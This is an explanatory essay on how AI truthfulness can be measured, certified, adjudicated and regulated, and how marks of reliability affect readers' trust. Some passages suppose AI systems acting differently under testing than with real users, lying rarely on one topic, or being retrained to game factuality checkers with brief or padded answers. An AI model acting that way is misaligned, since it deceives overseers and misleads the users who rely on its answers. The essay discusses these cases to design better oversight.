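In a related approach called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. The person would need to follow the objections but would not have to know the subject. The persuasion experiments give some reason for caution, since the people in them barely noticed when a chatbot was telling them falsehoods. However, those experiments did not include an opponent to point out the falsehoods, as a debate would.

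AI-assisted checking is routine in research. Language models extracted the claims from the replies in MASK, scored OpenAI's confessions and relabelled the lies that Hopkins and colleagues collected. In a sample of 150 MASK examples, the automated results matched human labels 86.4 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to compare models, but a developer who trained a model on such ratings would also reward replies that the judging model had wrongly approved.

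Evans and colleagues also suggest training models on tasks where false beliefs lead to failure, such as mathematical problems or work in a physical environment, so that no human has to judge what is true. A model might learn habits of accuracy this way, though it would still need direct training to apply them elsewhere. Few tasks in news are of this kind, because software can check a proof or run a program but can confirm that a minister said something only if somebody recorded it.

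## How truthfulness can be checked and enforced

A developer who has trained a model to be more truthful still has to convince people outside the company that it is. Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of institution for this. Certifiers would test a whole system before its release. Adjudicators would examine individual statements after release, usually in response to a complaint, and decide whether each was a negligent falsehood.

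A sales chatbot might tell every customer that only one item is left. A certifier would run many practice conversations with different amounts of stock and check whether the claim changed. An adjudicator would start from one customer's complaint, obtain the record of the conversation, and compare the chatbot's claim with the stock on that day.

A certifier needs access to the system and some assurance that the company will later deploy the same one. A company's chatbot can sign its messages with a cryptographic key to prove who runs it, but Evans and colleagues knew of no general way to prove that the software on a distant server is the version that passed. They suggest auditing companies occasionally and revoking certification from those that cheat. An adjudicator needs records of what the system said and in what context, and depends on people noticing falsehoods and complaining. Because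 certification and adjudication have different weaknesses, Evans and colleagues see a case for having both.

### Checking a paragraph claim by claim

Both institutions would need a way to judge text that is partly true. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculated precision, the share of these facts that a chosen source supports. A model's score is the average precision of its answers, leaving out refusals. When people checked ChatGPT's biographies against Wikipedia, the score was 58 percent.

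The invented report on the water company's lead tests contains eight such facts. In its press release, the company says it replaced the pipes in both affected homes and will test 200 more, but it gives no date and does not mention lead poisoning. The town's records show one replacement. When someone checks them after May 12, they also show one case of lead poisoning and the second set of results.

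| Atomic fact | Supported by the press release? | Supported by the town's records? |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested 400 homes | Yes | Yes |
| Two homes had too much lead | Yes | Yes |
| The company replaced the pipes in one of them | Yes | Yes |
| The company replaced the pipes in the other | Yes | No |
| The town has had no lead poisoning this year | No | No |
| The tap water is completely safe | No | No |
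| Results for another 200 homes will come out | Yes | Yes |
| They will come out on May 12 | No | Yes |

The report scores 5/8, or 62.5 percent, against either source, but the errors are different. Combining the sources would not resolve this difference, because they disagree about the pipes and the method assumes that a source does not contradict itself. The method also gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong date lowers the score as much as a false assurance that the water is safe. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia partly because these assumptions hold fairly well there, but they often fail in news.

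The score does not establish negligence either, since the statement about lead poisoning was reasonable when the chatbot wrote it.

SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues released in 2024, extended the method to other subjects and automated the search for evidence. A language model splits the text into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone ("the company" becomes the company's name), and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. It then searches Google and decides whether the results support each remaining claim. A later tool, VeriScore, extracts only claims that can be verified, so it would probably skip a sentence of pure opinion.

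### How often automatic checkers are wrong

Min and colleagues' automatic version of FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the human score for a model as a whole. This doesn't show that it judges individual claims as accurately, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score. If 60 of 100 claims are true, and a checker wrongly rejects ten true claims and wrongly accepts ten false ones, it gets the overall score exactly right while misjudging a fifth of the claims. An adjudicator has to rule on one claim, and so needs to know how often the checker misjudges individual claims.

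Results for automated checks of individual claims vary widely. SAFE agreed with human raters 72 percent of the time. When its developers reviewed a sample of 100 disagreements, they judged SAFE right in 76. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that a language model was 92 to 94 percent accurate on 500 atomic facts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), the checker agreed with researchers only 69 percent of the time on whether cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85 percent of those disagreements, the checker accepted a claim that the researchers did not.

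VeriScore has the opposite fault and rejects some true claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84 percent of the claims. Among the claims on which the two had agreed from the start, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of those it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. If its search finds no evidence for a true claim, VeriScore gives that claim the same label as a false one.

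People also disagree with one another. Amatya and colleagues' two annotators gave the same verdict on 78 percent of claims, and the two in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) agreed on 87.8 percent. Some of a checker's apparent mistakes are therefore verdicts on claims about which careful people disagree.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts in Japan. Even when given the text of the right web page, the models were only 65 to 75 percent accurate. All six did worse on claims that answered the question, such as whether an ambulance is free, than on supporting details. The four smaller models did much worse when they were also given the chatbot's full answer. One of them then accepted 93 percent of claims, up from 54 percent, apparently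 because it treated the answer as evidence for its own claims.

A developer can also train a model to do well on a checker without making it more truthful. Amatya and colleagues retrained one small model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy and found almost no significant gains. With one method, the model scored highest for precision on biographies because its answers were so brief that they gave fewer than one supported fact per person, compared with 12 before retraining. Another method rewarded the model for adding true but irrelevant claims. The retraining used smaller budgets than the original papers, so these results do not prove that the methods fail, but they show why Amatya and colleagues warn against certifying a system on automatic scores alone.

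### How many statements to check

Suppose a certifier wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one statement in 1,000 is false. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen statements would be 0.999ⁿ. The certifier needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 statements without a single error would be enough. One error would raise the requirement to about 4,740. The test is also hard on good systems:

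| True rate of false statements | Chance of no errors in 2,995 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

A system twice as accurate as the standard requires would fail certification more than three quarters of the time. To pass reliably, a developer would need a much more accurate system, or a certifier who checks more statements and allows a few errors.

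The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors in the same answer often share a cause. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of claims taken from each answer and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same answer. Niwa and colleagues' chatbot answers contained about 11 claims each. With a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2, and the certifier needs about 6,000 claims. Taking one claim from each of 3,000 answers would avoid the problem.

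Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 to have three professional annotators check each claim against the web. At that price, checking 3,000 claims would cost about $22,500, which a large AI company could easily afford for one test. But the company would have to pay again for each new version, and for each language or subject that had its own standard.

The annotators' accuracy is a bigger problem than the price. When two more people relabelled 50 of the Japanese claims, all the labels agreed for 94 percent of them. A disagreement rate of 6 percent is 60 times the error rate the certifier is trying to detect, so someone would have to investigate every apparent error thoroughly before counting it.

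For this reason, Evans and colleagues suggest checking claims in tiers, using cheap software first and expensive investigations only for doubtful cases. VeriScore shows how much this might reduce the number of claims people must check. Amatya and colleagues' sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so its results imply that the software wrongly rejects about a quarter of supported claims and wrongly accepts about 4 percent of unsupported ones. If those rates held for a system with three false claims in 3,000, VeriScore would flag about 800, nearly all of them true. People would then check about 800 claims instead of 3,000 and would probably still find the false ones.

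### Faults that a random sample misses

The sample also has to resemble real use. A certifier who asked a news chatbot only about capital cities could collect 3,000 correct answers without learning how accurately it reports an earthquake. Paid testers may ask tidier questions than the public does, and software that simulates users may behave differently from both groups.

A system that can tell test users from real ones could be truthful during testing and then lie to real users. Training could produce this behaviour without anyone planning it, if it rewarded the system for sales and penalised only the falsehoods that testers caught. Evans and colleagues suggest that certifiers could also examine the first few hundred real conversations after release, if the users agree. Adjudication also helps, because every complaint comes from real use.

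Even a representative sample can miss a rare and deliberate lie. A chatbot might answer every question accurately except those about one politician, which make up one in 10,000 of the questions it receives. A random sample of 3,000 questions would then have a 74 percent chance of containing none about that politician. Evans and colleagues compare this to a person who earns trust by being accurate and then tells one lie when the stakes are high.

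In worst-case testing, people or other AI systems look for such failures by trying many ways to make the system state a serious falsehood, especially on subjects where someone would gain from one. Evans and colleagues doubt that any system could always follow a rule against negligent falsehoods, because current kinds of model behave erratically on some unusual inputs. They would settle for narrower guarantees, such as that a system does not lie to defend an earlier mistake. Finding no failures in worst-case testing also gives weaker assurance than finding none in a random sample, because nobody can calculate the chance that a cleverer tester would have found one.

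### Full Fact's daily test

Outsiders can do some of this checking without a company's permission. In August 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, complained that no independent body was systematically testing chatbots in the public interest. It was already building *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, which tests leading models on the same questions every day.

The first results, in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 after ten weeks of questions. Staff annotated several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. These ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The annotators used five criteria:

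- Factuality, including whether the answer represents the evidence correctly.
- Transparency about sources and uncertainty.
- Timeliness, meaning that the information is current.
- Consistency from day to day and between different wordings.
- Civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old rules or figures as current, which could mislead people about what they are entitled to. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. One model failed to give a coherent answer.

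Daily repetition can expose a fault that a single test would miss, because a chatbot's answer to the same question may change from one day to the next. It also means that Full Fact tests what the public receives, so a company gains nothing by submitting a special version. Once Full Fact has published its questions, companies could still improve their answers to those particular questions.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate. Even if they had been a random sample and a chatbot had answered all of them correctly, the result would only rule out an error rate above about 13 percent. Asking each question 70 times does not solve this, because the repeated answers are about the same facts. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, generated more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from the government's website and tested 11 models. This is enough for precise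 averages, but software wrote the questions and the answers came from the government's own pages.

### Who decides what is true

Full Fact relies on professional fact-checkers, while the EBU used journalists, who know the news well but work for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience. MJRC's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* used experts in 15 countries to score answers for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. Experts can catch errors about their own country that an outsider would miss, but judging neutrality and tone is much more subjective than checking a date or a death toll.

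These people are still needed when fact-checking is automated. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment where models checked claims with and without summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score was 0.90 with the summaries and 0.27 without them. However, if PolitiFact has already ruled on a claim, the model only has to find the verdict and repeat it. Niwa and colleagues kept two fact-checking sites out of their evidence for this reason.

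The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of checker. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the models' ranking changed. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence from only 1,397 web domains, including those of Japanese government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. This restriction excludes anonymous rumours, but a claim that a ministry has misled the public would be hard to support from the ministry's own pages.

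Assessors can also influence the result through their choice of questions. Issues & Insights (2026), an American opinion site, published a test of 100 questions that sorted chatbots' errors into falsehoods from the political left and the right, and reported that every chatbot except Grok made more errors from the left. One question was what share of households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day, and the answer was less than 1 percent. The figure would have been much higher if the question had been about families who struggled to afford food at some point in the year. Both answers can be correct, so a biased assessor could get the result it wanted while marking every answer correctly.

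Crowd systems try to avoid appointing a judge. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes to correct posts, and other volunteers rate them. The software explains each rating as

average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X's Community Notes algorithm estimates viewpoints from patterns in past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the algorithm attributes that support to shared viewpoints, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If people who usually disagree both rate the note highly, its score rises, and X generally shows the note once the score reaches about 0.4.

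A government could not take control of this system by appointing a friendly chairman, though it could recruit many volunteers to influence it. The larger weakness is that the formula measures agreement between opponents, so a true correction may never appear if one side refuses to accept it. Most proposed notes never appear. A similar panel for AI statements would probably work well for obvious errors but give no ruling on many of the disputes where people most want one.

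### The danger of political capture

A body that decides what AI systems may say could become a tool of censorship or propaganda. Evans and colleagues take this objection seriously and mention the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a less dramatic case they describe, a government appoints sympathetic judges who make a few biased rulings. Later judges follow those rulings as precedent or train AI evaluators on them, so the bias outlasts the people who introduced it.

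A captured certifier could demand that developers train models to express approved opinions, and a captured adjudicator could suppress particular claims, such as a report of corruption. The restrictions could also spread to people, for example if employers or officials began to expect everyone to have their statements confirmed by an AI system.

The main safeguard is to let AI systems state unpopular views with a caveat. Evans and colleagues would treat any ban on stating an opinion even with caveats as a warning sign. They also want evaluators to hear the developer's evidence, publish detailed reasons for their rulings, base those rulings on evidence instead of precedent, and keep reviewing them. If a penalised statement turned out to be true, the evaluators could reverse the penalty.

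Having several bodies would make it harder for one group to control every verdict, but easier for it to control at least one. Suppose that each of five bodies has an independent 10 percent chance of capture. The chance that at least one is captured is 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single body, while the chance that a majority are captured is under 1 percent. Several bodies are therefore safer than one if rulings require a majority, but more dangerous if any one of them can block a statement. The benefit mostly disappears if the same government funds or threatens all five.

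These safeguards would work best in a country with independent courts and a free press. A government that already controls the media could ignore them, and could cite truthfulness to justify controls it wanted anyway. That is a strong reason to begin with voluntary certificates and public tests like Full Fact's, which can embarrass a company without giving anyone the power to censor its chatbot.

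### Suing over a false statement

Courts already rule on some falsehoods. Evans and colleagues expected the usual legal tests of fault and harm to fit AI systems poorly, and early defamation cases partly support this expectation.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, and the journalist found that it was false and did not publish it. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings, would not have taken the statement as fact. It also found that Walters had suffered no damage and had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.

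An adjudicator applying Evans and colleagues' standard would decide only whether the accusation was a negligent falsehood. The journalist's doubts and the lack of damage would not matter, and a general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes would not excuse a confident accusation.

In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company sued in 2025 because Google's AI summaries had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading this, so its case that it was harmed is much stronger than Walters's was. The summary also appeared in ordinary search results, where readers may be less wary than a journalist experimenting with a chatbot.

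German law offers a quicker remedy, the preliminary injunction. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued one against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. A claimant seeking an order to stop a false statement does not have to prove intent to deceive.

Defamation law protects the reputations of identifiable people and organisations, so a chatbot that wrongly tells a town its tap water is safe has defamed nobody. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call this wider problem "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident answers that contain errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry more about gradual damage to science, education and shared knowledge than about any single answer. They found that duties to tell the truth in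 European law mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or public bodies.

One proposal would give providers of language models a legal duty to reduce careless speech. Like the standard against negligent falsehoods, this duty would not depend on an intention to deceive. The proposal would also give the public a say in how providers meet the duty, so that a few companies do not decide privately what counts as true.

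Some organisations want similar duties. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU asked for enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news. At the same event, the children's rights group 5Rights asked that developers prove that AI systems affecting children are safe and accurate before releasing them, which would amount to compulsory certification. Britain has taken a looser approach. In Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, describes British regulation as based on principles rather than detailed rules.

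### Labels are not accuracy

Lawmakers have gone further with rules about labelling. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of existing systems more time to add the machine-readable marks, but did not propose delaying the duty on published text.

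European publishers do not have to disclose AI text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption makes sense if editors catch errors, but it applies even when they don't. CNET's editors missed errors in more than half of its AI-drafted financial articles, and a European publisher with the same process could probably have published them without a label. An accurate weather report would need a label if a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed it.

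New York's FAIR News Act, a bill introduced in early 2026, would require news organisations to label material that AI has substantially written and to have a person review it before publication. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from large AI providers, but not text. Requiring review comes closer to requiring accuracy than requiring a label does, but an editor can review an article and still miss a false quotation.

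The table compares the EU's rule on published text with a rule against negligent falsehoods, for AI-written articles on matters of public interest.

| Article | EU labelling rule | Rule against negligent falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, unreviewed and unlabelled | Breach | No breach |
| False, labelled and unreviewed | No breach | Breach if an AI system could have recognised the error |
| False, reviewed by an editor and unlabelled | No breach | Breach if an AI system could have recognised the error |

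The two rules also need different evidence. To enforce the labelling rule, a regulator has to show that AI wrote an article and that no editor took responsibility for it. Pangram can help with the first point but not the second, and a content farm could name an editor who never reads the articles. To enforce the accuracy rule, the regulator has to show that a statement is false and that an AI system could have detected that it was false. If that rule applied only to AI, the regulator would also have to show that a machine wrote the statement, and publishers of false articles would have a new reason to pretend that people had written them.

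## How a truthful system could earn trust

If regulators enforced a rule against negligent falsehoods, some sources would become more reliable, but readers would gain little unless they could tell which ones. Trust is warranted only when it matches how reliable the source is, and people can misjudge reliability in either direction. In the conspiracy theory experiments, people gave unwarranted trust to the chatbot that misled them, finding it more informative than the one that corrected them.

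Figures from 2025 suggest that trust in chatbots doesn't closely match their reliability. In the *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a six-country survey by the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute, 29 percent of people said they trusted ChatGPT, 18 percent trusted Gemini and 12 percent trusted Copilot. Yet the EBU's journalists found significant accuracy problems in about a fifth of each chatbot's answers. Familiarity probably explains much of the difference in trust. The report attributes the even lower figures for most other brands mainly to low awareness.

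### One hundred reports

Suppose a reader sees 100 equally plausible news reports, of which 30 are false, and cannot tell which. Believing them all means accepting 30 falsehoods, while believing none means rejecting 70 true reports. Believing a random half does not help, because about 35 of those 50 reports would be true and 15 false, the same proportions as before.

Now suppose the reader learns that 40 of the reports come from a source known to be 99 percent reliable. On average, 39.6 of those are true and 0.4 are false. The other 60 must contain the remaining 30.4 true reports and 29.6 false ones, so only about 51 percent of them are true.

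The reader's gain depends on how harmful a mistake is. If each true report the reader believes earns 1 point and each false one loses c points, believing everything scores 70 − 30c and believing nothing scores 0. The table shows the best score available before and after the reader learns about the reliable source.

| Cost of believing a false report (c) | Best score before | Best score after | What to believe after |
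|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | All 100 reports |
| 2 | 10 | 38.8 | The 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 37.6 | The 40 |
| 20 | 0 | 31.6 | The 40 |

When mistakes do little harm, the reader should believe everything either way and gains nothing. When a mistake does five times as much harm as a true report does good, a reader who previously had to ignore all the news can now use 40 reports. If a mistake did more than 99 times as much harm, the reader should not believe even this source without a further check.

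Readers now have good reason to doubt the other 60 reports more, even though those reports have not changed. That is unfair to the publishers of the 30.4 true ones, who have an incentive to show that they are reliable too. Evans and colleagues count such justified trust among the main benefits of truthful AI. They also expect it to make new services possible, such as an AI system that brokers a deal between two people who do not trust each other.

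### Visible, costly to fake and checked

A public commitment to truthfulness could identify the 40 reports, for example through a mark that a certifier lets reliable sources use, but it would help only under certain conditions.

Readers have to see the mark. If a chatbot summarises a report and leaves the mark out, its users again have 100 reports they cannot tell apart. Advanced Television reported that Luis Jiménez of the EBU complained at a United Nations event in July 2026 that AI companies come between newsrooms and audiences and hide bylines and editorial principles. The EBU's members compete with those companies, but his complaint also applies to any mark of reliability.

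The mark also has to be costly to fake. If liars copied it onto 20 of the false reports, 60 reports would carry it and only 66 percent of those would be true. Of the 40 without it, 76 percent would be true, so readers who relied on the mark would do worse than readers who avoided it. A penalty deters copying if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from lying

If a company stands to gain $10,000 from a false claim and has a 5 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000 to deter it. Honest companies would accept such a penalty only if certifiers rarely made mistakes.

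Finally, someone has to keep checking the source's reliability. If it fell from 99 to 90 percent, four of the source's 40 reports would be false, and an ordinary reader would probably not notice, because the false reports would be as plausible as the true ones. The certifiers and adjudicators that Evans and colleagues propose would have to detect the change.

### What labels do to trust

Most experiments in this area have tested labels that state who or what wrote a text. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, each person saw 16 headlines, half of them true and half written by ChatGPT, and rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its rating by 2.66 percentage points, while labelling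 it false lowered it by 9.33 points.

The AI label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, including headlines that people had written. Without labels, participants had rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones, so the label reduced trust in accurate text that readers would otherwise have accepted.

In the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label made people more sceptical if they had been told that AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article, or if they had received no explanation, but not if they had been told that AI only improved the style or wrote a first draft. Without an explanation, people apparently assume that nobody supervised the machine, so the label hurts a newspaper that carefully edits an AI draft about as much as it hurts a content farm.

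*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a later British experiment on a nationally representative sample, also found that labels lowered accuracy ratings but had limited effects beyond that. Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the person who discloses it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann that found this effect whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Newspapers rarely disclose AI use, and this loss of trust gives them a commercial reason not to.

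Detailed disclosures of AI use may lower trust more than brief ones. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or written from reports by mainstream outlets. Some articles had no disclosure, some had one line about AI, and others had a paragraph with a description of what the AI had done, a statement that a human journalist or editor had reviewed the result, and an address for reporting errors. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the long version, although about two thirds of participants said they preferred detailed disclosures.

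Participants also checked an article's source more often when it had a disclosure, and most often when the disclosure was long. Readers who check more may end up with more accurate beliefs, even though a publisher would see the fall in trust as a loss. The study had only 40 participants, so its results are only suggestive. In interviews, participants also said they checked more out of interest in the topic than out of distrust.

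When only some items carry a credibility warning, people also find the others more believable, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Some increase in belief is reasonable, because if fact-checkers marked 10 of the 30 false reports in the example, 70 of the remaining 90 would be true. Readers should then raise their confidence in an unmarked report from 70 to 78 percent. But they would be wrong to assume that somebody has checked every report without a warning. A mark for reliable sources has the opposite effect, since it gives readers reason to doubt anything without the mark.

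An AI label gives readers no such reason, because it shows how a text was made, not whether it is true. Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, tested labels on real AI-generated news articles in the United States. Altay and Gilardi report that readers found the labelled articles less trustworthy, but not less accurate or fair. Trust fell much less when the article came with a list of the AI's sources.

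### Trust without opening the sources

Citations can raise trust even if nobody follows them. The AOP, a trade body for British online publishers, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 1,000 people. Reeves (2026) reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that trust in an AI answer was above 90 percent when people completely trusted the source it cited, about 25 percent when they felt neutral, and about 10 percent when they completely distrusted it. This result suits the AOP's members, who would like AI companies to pay for their work. It is also a correlation, and people who trust newspapers may be more trusting in general.

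Far fewer people open the links. In the same survey, 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34 percent for a Google search with an AI summary and 37 percent for Google's conversational AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Their actual behaviour may differ. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, which did not come from a publishers' body, a third of people said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers, and 28 percent said they rarely or never did.

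A chatbot can make a claim seem credible by citing a newspaper that never made it. About one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources, and most readers would not find out.

Not every reader has to check the source, as long as those who do can warn the others. If each reader has a 26 percent chance of opening the source, the chance that none of ten readers opens it is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 percent. This protects readers of a published article better than users of a chatbot, because each chatbot answer may be unique to one person. Public records of chatbots' answers to standard questions, like those in Full Fact's daily test, give users some of the same protection.

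### More use, with little interest in reliability

Overall trust in news fell to 37 percent in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, the lowest since 2015. Over the same year, the share of people using chatbots for news each week rose from 7 to 10 percent, though not in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette's *news publishing trends for 2026*. These two trends do not show that people are abandoning newspapers because they trust chatbots more.

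A separate nine-country survey by the same institute better shows why people use AI. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reports that 64 percent chose faster and easier answers as a main reason, and 56 percent chose being able to interact in ordinary language. Only 21 percent said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. Many people have no strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy.

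Still, 72 percent of those who used AI for news trusted the answers. This group is partly self-selected, since people who distrust chatbots are less likely to ask them about the news. Many people also see AI answers without choosing to. In the previous week, 57 percent of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine. A mark that appears only in a chatbot's settings or terms of service is therefore close to useless.

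### Doubt and corrections

A system can also help people decide which of its answers to check by saying when it is unsure. Suppose it gives 60 answers without qualification, and 99 percent of them are right. It begins another 40 with "probably", and 70 percent of those are right. A user who notices the word can rely on the 60 and check the 40, instead of treating all 100 as about 87 percent likely to be right.

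Expressing uncertainty can earn trust only if the wording matches the system's accuracy and appears where people will see it. Caveats may also somewhat reduce trust in a company in the short term, as detailed disclosures did in Prajod and colleagues' study, even when they make the remaining trust better justified.

Corrections create a similar problem. If two newspapers each print 50 errors a year, and one corrects 40 while the other corrects five, readers who count corrections will trust the second more, although it leaves 45 errors uncorrected and the first leaves 10. A newspaper that changes a disputed passage without a note, as the *Sacramento Bee* did, draws no attention to it.

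Experiments with chatbots and misleading articles show that corrections can repair false beliefs, but not that they make people trust the source that issues them. A certifier could help by publishing the share of known errors that each source has corrected, so that correcting an error openly would count in the source's favour.

### People who make no commitment

Liars have no reason to volunteer for a truthfulness standard, and a developer's commitment cannot bind everyone who uses its models. El and Zou retrained two freely available models to win sales and votes, and anybody else could do the same on their own computers. A certificate would therefore have to cover a particular service with an identifiable operator, because a promise about the original model is little evidence of how a retrained copy will behave.

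In the worked example, readers can benefit even if liars never join, which is a partial reply. Once reliable sources are easy to recognise, people can discount the rest. How much they should discount depends on how many reliable sources have joined. In this table, the marked reports are always 99 percent reliable and 70 of the 100 reports are true.

| Reports with the mark | Share of the others that are true |
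|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 68.5% |
| 40 | 50.7% |
| 60 | 26.5% |
| 70 | 2.3% |

The absence of the mark gives readers almost no information if only five reports carry it, but once nearly all honest publishers have it, an unmarked report is probably false. The price of certification therefore matters, because if many local newspapers could not afford it, readers would wrongly distrust them.

Distrust also does little to protect people from text they have already read, as Goldstein and colleagues' propaganda experiment showed. The mark would do more good if search engines, social networks and chatbots used it to decide what to show. Evans and colleagues consider letting large technology platforms set truthfulness standards themselves, as well as passing laws to bind companies that won't volunteer.

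Both arrangements leave gaps. A platform that earns money from attention may not want to hide popular falsehoods, and a law has little effect on an anonymous operator in another country. False text can also enter through a trusted source, as happened with the invented freelancers. The reply to this objection holds only if marked sources check what they accept from others.

### Fluent answers and cautious ones

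A company that meets the standard might still lose its customers. Suppose chatbot A answers 100 questions and gets 85 right, while chatbot B declines ten of them and gets 84 of the other 90 right. A makes 15 errors and B makes six. A user sees all ten of B's refusals but may discover only a tenth of the errors, about one or two of A's and at most one of B's, so A looks better to that user.

With the scoring from the worked example, A is worth 85 − 15c and B is worth 84 − 6c, so B is better whenever c is more than one ninth. Most people asking about medicine, law or an election would therefore be better off with B. They would need to know the error rates to realise this, and the low share of people who use AI for its reliability suggests that few would look them up.

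Published tests can supply that information, and some customers have strong reasons to use it. A newspaper or hospital that buys a chatbot for its staff suffers some of the consequences of the chatbot's mistakes and has the resources to compare products. People who use a free chatbot to settle an argument may never learn that it was wrong. Market pressure for caution is therefore likely to be strongest where errors do serious damage and someone eventually discovers them.

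Developers can also reduce the conflict. Users lose little from a system's caution if it knows a great deal and declines only when it is unsure, and Gemini 4 Carbon's test results suggest that developers can come close to this. If cautious systems gave up many correct answers or responded much more slowly, people would probably choose more convenient ones.

### When a trusted system is wrong

People who trust a system check it less, so each of its errors can do more harm, a problem called over-reliance. Whether extra trust does more harm than good depends on how much more reliable the system has become. The figures below are invented.

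| Chatbot | Errors per 1,000 answers | Share of errors that users believe | Errors believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with wary users | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Twice as reliable, with trusting users | 50 | 95% | 47.5 |
| Ten times as reliable, with trusting users | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |

A certificate for the second chatbot would lead people to believe more errors, even though the chatbot had improved. Users would also accept more of its correct answers, so the certificate could still be worthwhile when mistakes do little harm. For serious subjects, a certifier would do better to publish the error rate than to award a pass, so that users don't treat 95 percent accuracy as if it were 99.9 percent.

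The calculation leaves out how errors are distributed. When people consult many independent sources, one source's mistake usually conflicts with what the others report, but millions of people who rely on the same chatbot may all receive the same false answer on the same day. Trust also makes an error less likely to be discovered, because fewer users check the sources. If the share of users who open a source fell from 26 to 5 percent, the chance that none of ten users opened one would rise from about 5 to 60 percent.

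Evans and colleagues worry that relying on a fixed authority could gradually make human beliefs harder to revise. Comparing answers from several independently built systems would help, as long as the systems did not make the same errors.

Chatbot companies could also correct errors more directly than newspapers can. A newspaper does not know who read a false sentence, but a chatbot company may have a record of every account that received one. It could send those users a correction, or show one when they next opened the chatbot. To do so, it would have to keep records of their conversations, which some users would reasonably refuse to allow.
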